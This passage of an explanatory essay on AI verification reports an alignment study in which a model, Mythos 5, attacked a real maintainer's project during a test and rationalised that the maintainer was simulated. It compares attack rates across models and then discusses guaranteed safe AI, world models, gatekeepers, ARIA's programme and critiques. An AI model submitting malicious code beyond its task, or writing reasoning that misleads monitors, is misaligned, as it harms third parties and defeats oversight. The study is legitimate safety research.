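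Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this run from just before the submission, with another program inventing the responses so that no action reached the internet. Long runs exceed what a model can read at once, so the agent works from a summary of its earlier steps. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to this summary, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With all 16 added, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25.

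When asked separately about the situation, the model usually answered, after about four clarifications, that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope, yet it attacked when it resumed the task. Abstract states based on a model's answers to questions may therefore predict its actions poorly.

A mistaken belief that the maintainer was simulated doesn't fully explain these results. The original summary had misleadingly used words such as "persona" and "sim", but Järviniemi and colleagues replaced them with neutral wording in every replay. They think "motivated reasoning" is likely, meaning that the model's conclusions depended partly on what would let it finish the task. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, all for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 cited the presence of an instruction file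 for an AI coding assistant, which many human developers use, in 90% of its answers. The researchers suspect that training rewarded this kind of reasoning, but they call their evidence indirect because they don't have the training data.

Replaying different models from the same state also shows how much the next step depends on the model. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that in Anthropic's replays Mythos 5 started the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Transition probabilities estimated from one model's logs can therefore be badly wrong for another.

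Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task. They also recorded how often the models correctly wrote in their reasoning that the results of their actions were fabricated.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
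| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

GPT-6 Astra's 32% may be too high as an estimate of real use, because a model may act more freely when it recognizes that nobody can be hurt. The newer Anthropic models' low rates may be too low, because these models suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that they were in an alignment test, which checks whether they respect the limits they have been given. Better training could also explain the improvement, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't separate the two explanations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree on which explanation is right.

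Some low rates have practical causes. When GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gave up an attack, the main reason they gave in their reasoning was an obstacle, such as being unable to create an account. They might attack more often where it is easier. Opus 4.8 also ran out of reading capacity in 153 of its 200 runs, so its 8% rate comes largely from runs that stopped early.

Discarding the runs in which the model's reasoning mentions a test probably won't remove every run in which it recognized one. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked afterwards what the test was for, it identified alignment as at least part of the purpose in 45%. The question may have prompted some of those answers.

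A model's statement that it is in a simulation is also not good evidence that it is in one. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for how often such reasoning appears in the company's internal use. They recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. Such reasoning can also mislead a monitor. In one of Anthropic's incidents, its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's conduct, because the reasoning made the actions look justified. Abstract states based on actions, such as "submitted code to a project outside the task", avoid this problem, but engineers have to define in advance what counts as outside the task.

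## World models in proposals for guaranteed safe AI

A Markov chain built from an agent's logs goes out of date when the provider changes the language model, because the chain describes the agent. In another approach, engineers model the AI's surroundings instead of the AI, and a separate program checks what the AI proposes before it takes effect. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) call such systems "guaranteed safe". The paper's 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and several specialists in formal verification.

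### Checking what the AI proposes

Besides the AI, such a system needs three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which establishes how reliably the AI, or one of its outputs, meets the specification according to the world model.

Suppose the delivery robot's learned planner proposes three jobs in a row, starting from a charge of 9. In the world model, each job uses 2 or 3 units, and the specification forbids a charge of 0. The verifier rejects the plan because three jobs could use all 9 units. It accepts two jobs followed by a visit to the dock, because two jobs leave at least 3 units. Advocates often call a verifier used this way a gatekeeper.

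For Dalrymple and colleagues, a guarantee can be a proof that nothing can go wrong, an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that approaches the correct bound as the computation continues. They rank verifiers from level 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to level 10 (a proof that people can read and check), and want at least level 8 for strong guarantees. Automated red-teaming, in which a program searches for inputs that make the AI fail, is at level 4.

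In proposals for guaranteed safe AI, the world model is the abstraction, and the concrete system is whatever part of the world the AI can affect. Without a world model, engineers can prove properties only of the AI's inputs and outputs, such as that refunds stay within a limit. Whether a medicine harms a patient depends on what happens after the output. The world model therefore has to include every future effect that matters to the specification, and over-approximate these effects where feasible.

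Retraining the robot's planner doesn't affect the guarantee, because the verifier checks every plan in the same way. Dalrymple and colleagues expect this to reduce the work of ensuring safety over time, since developers can reuse a world model for each new AI system but have to repeat their tests for each one. The robot's surroundings can still change, and the paper advises designers to assume they will, partly because powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations.

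### Grades of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | What would justify relying on it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data | Nothing explicit |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Tests of its predictions |
| 2 | A learned model that generates many possible causal models, each with a probability | It gives enough weight to models that people have made, such as published scientific ones |
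| 3 | One or more causal models, perhaps drafted with machine learning | Human experts have audited them fully |
| 4 | Models of real-world phenomena | A proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Nothing about the world needs justifying |

Level 4's definition of a sound abstraction is close to the homomorphism condition, since the abstract model must account for every step of the concrete system. Unlike that condition, it allows one concrete state to correspond to several abstract states, and its steps have probabilities. The braking proof and the TaxiNet tables would probably be at Level 3, because engineers can read every equation and number in them.

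Level 4 would take an enormous amount of computation. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building such models in layers, the way scientists describe a fluid in terms of molecules and molecules in terms of atoms. They add that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can derive from physics alone.

A single system can combine models of different levels, with a strong model of its own sensors and a weaker one of the people around it. For people, Dalrymple and colleagues propose listing possible behaviours without probabilities and having the verifier check the specification for each one. Prebet and colleagues took a similar approach to the car in front.

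The paper also allows for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. The formula has the same form as Bian and Abate's bound for Markov chains, and it is useful only if someone knows ε. Engineers can estimate ε for a table of camera errors, but they would have to guess it for a model of a national economy.

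### The difficulty as Seshia described it

Sanjit Seshia, one of the 17 authors, had described the underlying difficulty years earlier in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017; first version 2016). The paper lists five challenges for proving AI systems correct. Two concern the abstraction, and the other three are writing specifications, building faster tools, and designing systems to be correct from the start.

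One of the two challenges is modelling the environment. Engineers who verify a device driver know exactly which signals cross its boundary, so they can let the environment send any of them in any order. For a car in rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter. Even if engineers know the variables, letting them vary freely will probably produce so many spurious violations that the results are useless. For example, every speed above zero is unsafe in a model where a pedestrian can appear anywhere at any moment.

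The other difficulty is modelling a system that learns. In traditional verification, engineers have the complete program or circuit, and the abstraction only has to make it smaller. A learned component changes as new data arrives, so either the proof must cover its future versions or engineers must check the component again after each change. Salado et al. made a similar point about tests in 2021.

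Seshia and colleagues suggest looking for assumptions about the environment that are sufficient for safety and that the system can check while it runs. The weakest such assumptions would be ideal, but they may be too hard to check in a moving car, so engineers may have to use stronger ones. Păsăreanu and colleagues later derived the weakest assumption for TaxiNet's estimates. Seshia and colleagues also advise writing specifications for the whole system, since it is much easier to define a minimum distance between a car and other objects than to define what counts as a pedestrian.

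A gatekeeper checks an AI's outputs, not how the AI produced them, so it avoids most of the problem of modelling a system that learns. It still needs a model of the environment, which becomes harder to build as the range of things the AI can do grows.

### What ARIA built, changed and dropped

The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is trying to put the proposal into practice. Its programme, described in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, has £59 million and began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the 2024 paper's lead author. It originally had three parts:

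- tools for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs;
- an £18 million award to a non-profit organisation that would develop the machine learning;
- applications in areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams received funding for the applications.

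ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part in late 2025, shortly before applications for the main award closed, and put the £18 million into the tools. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations. He now expected general-purpose models to acquire most of the necessary skills without a dedicated project.

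ARIA then dropped a planned second round of physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, although the existing projects will run to completion. The programme had aimed to show that companies could offer powerful AI through a gatekeeper instead of a general chat service. Because a gatekeeper can't protect against people who use the same AI without it, the plan relied on the assumption that the most dangerous models might not become openly available. ARIA considers that assumption false.

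ARIA (2026) announced in April that Dalrymple had handed the programme to Nora Ammann, another of the paper's authors. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely to arrive in time. The programme now aims mainly to make society more resilient, and it ends in late 2027.

By December 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, including work on containing AI agents and protecting code that runs on millions of Android devices. Under an open call described on the funding page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme, teams are to work in eight-week cycles, after which a separate red team attacks each verified system.

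The tools are still being developed. They include a language for world models that combine continuous, random and undetermined behaviour, and a database in which many AI agents can edit models and proofs at once. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

Software suits the method better than a power grid does. A program is already a formal object, so the world model only has to cover the machine it runs on and the attacker's abilities. In an earlier programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter. The model of the machine can still be wrong, and Dalrymple and colleagues mention that hackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting the physical properties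 of the hardware. ARIA's red team can test whether the world model is accurate, because it isn't limited to the threat model assumed in the proofs.

### Modelling people and biology

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to symbols, while the threats people worry about involve bodies and minds that nobody can model. In his example, engineers used a verification tool to show that the Perseverance lander's onboard software had no internal faults, but this didn't prove that the spacecraft would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about 20% of the failure risk to software.

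One example in the 2024 paper is screening DNA sequences for harmful uses. Dickson writes that predicting how a new virus affects a person would require a computer to simulate the virus and the whole body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the same criticism in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* and compares the request to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

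Ammann replied to both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, before she took over the programme. She argues that a model can be correct without being precise. To show that a virus can't infect people, it is enough to show that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell. That means modelling each viral protein against each protein on the cell's surface, within a patch about 100 nanometres in radius. The result over-approximates the danger, because many sequences that can enter cells are harmless, and Ammann acknowledges that ruling them all out would block some gene therapies.

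The reply greatly reduces the modelling problem, but it also narrows the property being verified. Dickson points out that a sequence can do harm without entering cells as a virus, for example if someone inserts it into human DNA with gene-editing tools. Each such route to harm would need its own model. Predictions about which proteins bind may also come from learned models, whose errors would then need bounds.

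Steve Omohundro, another of the paper's authors, describes a version that needs no biology. In a comment on Ammann's reply, he suggests that a biosafety board approve a list of permitted sequences, so that engineers would have to prove only that the synthesis machine can't make anything else. The board could still be wrong about a sequence, but its judgement would be outside the proof and open to inspection.

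Ammann concedes that the method doesn't suit chatbots, because language is too open-ended for safety to be specified formally. To protect people from manipulation, she proposes limiting what an AI can communicate. If the verifier accepts only an answer that is provably correct and provably the only correct one, the AI can only give that answer or decline, which conveys one bit of information. One commenter applied the same limit to manipulation. This would replace a model of human psychology with the much weaker assumption that a few bits can't manipulate anyone. But few questions have a provably unique answer, and the commenter pointed out that the AI could send extra information through the time it takes to respond.

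Hatfield-Dodds answers that advocates discuss closed, well-understood domains when they argue that the method is feasible, but general AI when they argue that it is necessary. Ammann argues in the method's defence that many narrow applications could together protect a great deal, especially critical infrastructure. Whether that protection is enough depends on how much of the danger passes through systems that engineers can model.

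Dalrymple and colleagues also offer a general argument that good enough models are possible. They reason that an AI that can reliably carry out a complicated, dangerous plan must be able to predict the world, so accurate models must exist. But a model that can predict one successful attack is weak evidence that a model good enough for a guarantee exists, because a guarantee has to cover every plan that might cause harm.

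### Starting facts

The homomorphism condition requires the abstract model to include every state in which the real system may start. Dickson doubts that anyone could collect the facts this requires for the threats that matter most. For example, researchers at Google took years to map about a millionth of a human brain, finishing in 2024 and producing 1.4 petabytes of data.

Ammann responds that only a model with exact predictions needs exact starting facts. A model that represents uncertainty can use ranges. Suppose the speed of the car approaching the level crossing is known only to be between 19 and 21 m/s. The proof is still sound if engineers calculate with 21 m/s, but the car may then accelerate only if the crossing is at least 47.1 metres away, rather than the 42.8 metres required at exactly 20 m/s.

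But the range has to contain the true value, and only measurement can establish that. A range also doesn't help if the model leaves out a fact, such as a second crossing before the first.

Dickson also asks how anyone can know that the machine they are using is the one described in the proof. Checking would require inspecting its circuits, which the user of an online AI service can't do. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. These could reveal a change like the one Facchini found, where the model name stayed the same, but they would not show that the proof's model of the hardware is accurate.

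### The cost of caution

Engineers can always make a model sound by allowing more behaviour, but a model that allows everything can't support any useful proof. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that sound and informative over-approximations are feasible for guaranteed safe AI. Refining the model can help a great deal in small systems, as it did with Bacci and Parker's cruise controller. But the computation required grows quickly with system size, so that result is weak evidence that refinement would work for hospitals or economies.

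Ammann's main answer is to prove less at a time. In one design, the verifier checks only that a simple backup controller could still bring the system to safety after the next two or so steps. If not, the backup takes over at once. The braking controller's rule is similar, since it requires only that the car could still stop. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving an AI system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again.

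A runtime monitor can detect signs that the world model is wrong. Ammann's example is Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which trained in a simulation fitted to data. Its designers modeled the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to win matches against people. The simulation has no proven error limit, but a monitor could detect when the ball's motion differs from the simulation's predictions and switch to a backup controller.

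Hatfield-Dodds considers monitoring an excellent idea but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". Monitoring is compatible with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the world model and the monitor tests that model. But the fallback also depends on a model. On the wet road, full braking was the fallback, and it failed for the same reason as the original proof. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, the backup system has its own world model, with weaker assumptions and fewer requirements. That backup would work on the wet road if its assumptions allowed for poor braking.

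A monitor also can't check every condition that a proof relies on. As *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* explains, some conditions depend on hidden physical states or future events, and others take too long to evaluate while the system runs.

Both sides support using AI to produce verified software, although Hatfield-Dodds says this is no substitute for work on AI safety. ARIA's turn to cybersecurity has therefore moved it to the area its critics objected to least. The more disputed claim, that engineers can build sound and useful models of physical and social systems, remains mostly untested.

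### When the world model is learned too

Dickson accepts that AI will help to find proofs but doubts that it will help much with writing these models before it surpasses human experts. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft models and suggest counterexamples while people audit the results. In the 2026 plan, Ammann observes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions. If AI also drafts or learns those, the abstraction becomes another component that changes from release to release.

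Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, show how easily developers can miss such changes. They tested V-JEPA 2, a Meta model that learns from video to predict how scenes develop, on 506 pairs of videos. In each pair, one video shows a possible event and the other an impossible one, such as a solid object passing through a barrier, and the model should find the possible one more plausible. They ran each test with four settings for how much of the video the model could use and took the majority verdict, or no verdict if the results split two against two.

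They then changed only the program that runs the tests and calculates the scores, leaving the model as it was.

| Version of the test program | Tests with a verdict | Correct verdicts | Accuracy | Tests whose result differs from the corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a fault in the averaging | 470 | 227 | 48.3% | 11 |
| Fault corrected | 470 | 228 | 48.5% | – |
| Different rule for using earlier frames | 442 | 226 | 51.1% | 214 |

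With the new rule, 114 tests came out worse and 100 better. The number of correct verdicts fell, and accuracy rose only because fewer tests had a verdict. A developer who required only that accuracy not fall would have approved both changes. Huo and colleagues therefore treat the model, its settings and the test program as one versioned unit, and compare versions test by test.

V-JEPA 2 did no better than guessing on this benchmark, while another model, Cosmos 3 Nano, was right in 70.6% of the tests with a verdict. Both results fall far short of the standard for a sound abstraction, which must never rule out anything that can happen.

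In other systems, the world model is readable, but a learned component fills it in. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* describes systems that turn camera images into a list of objects, positions and relationships, and then reason about it. The abstraction map is then a neural network, which can produce a correctly formatted but false entry, such as "no pedestrian within 10 metres", and every later step of the proof will rely on it. The paper recommends that the network report its uncertainty, the conditions under which its output is valid, and "unknown" when it can't tell. It also recommends versioning these agreements about the network's output together with the model, its training data and its area of use.

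ARIA's planned database would similarly keep a history of every change to a world model and recheck only the affected proofs. Suppose engineers change the robot's world model so that a job may use up to 4 units instead of 3. The database would have to recheck the plan of two jobs, which still passes with 1 unit left. If they change the model so that a job always uses exactly 2 units, every old safety proof remains valid, because the new model allows nothing that the old one excluded. The database would accept this change even though the real robot sometimes uses 3 units. The proof checker is a small fixed program, so it avoids the regress of verifying adaptive models, but it can't check whether a job really uses 2 units.
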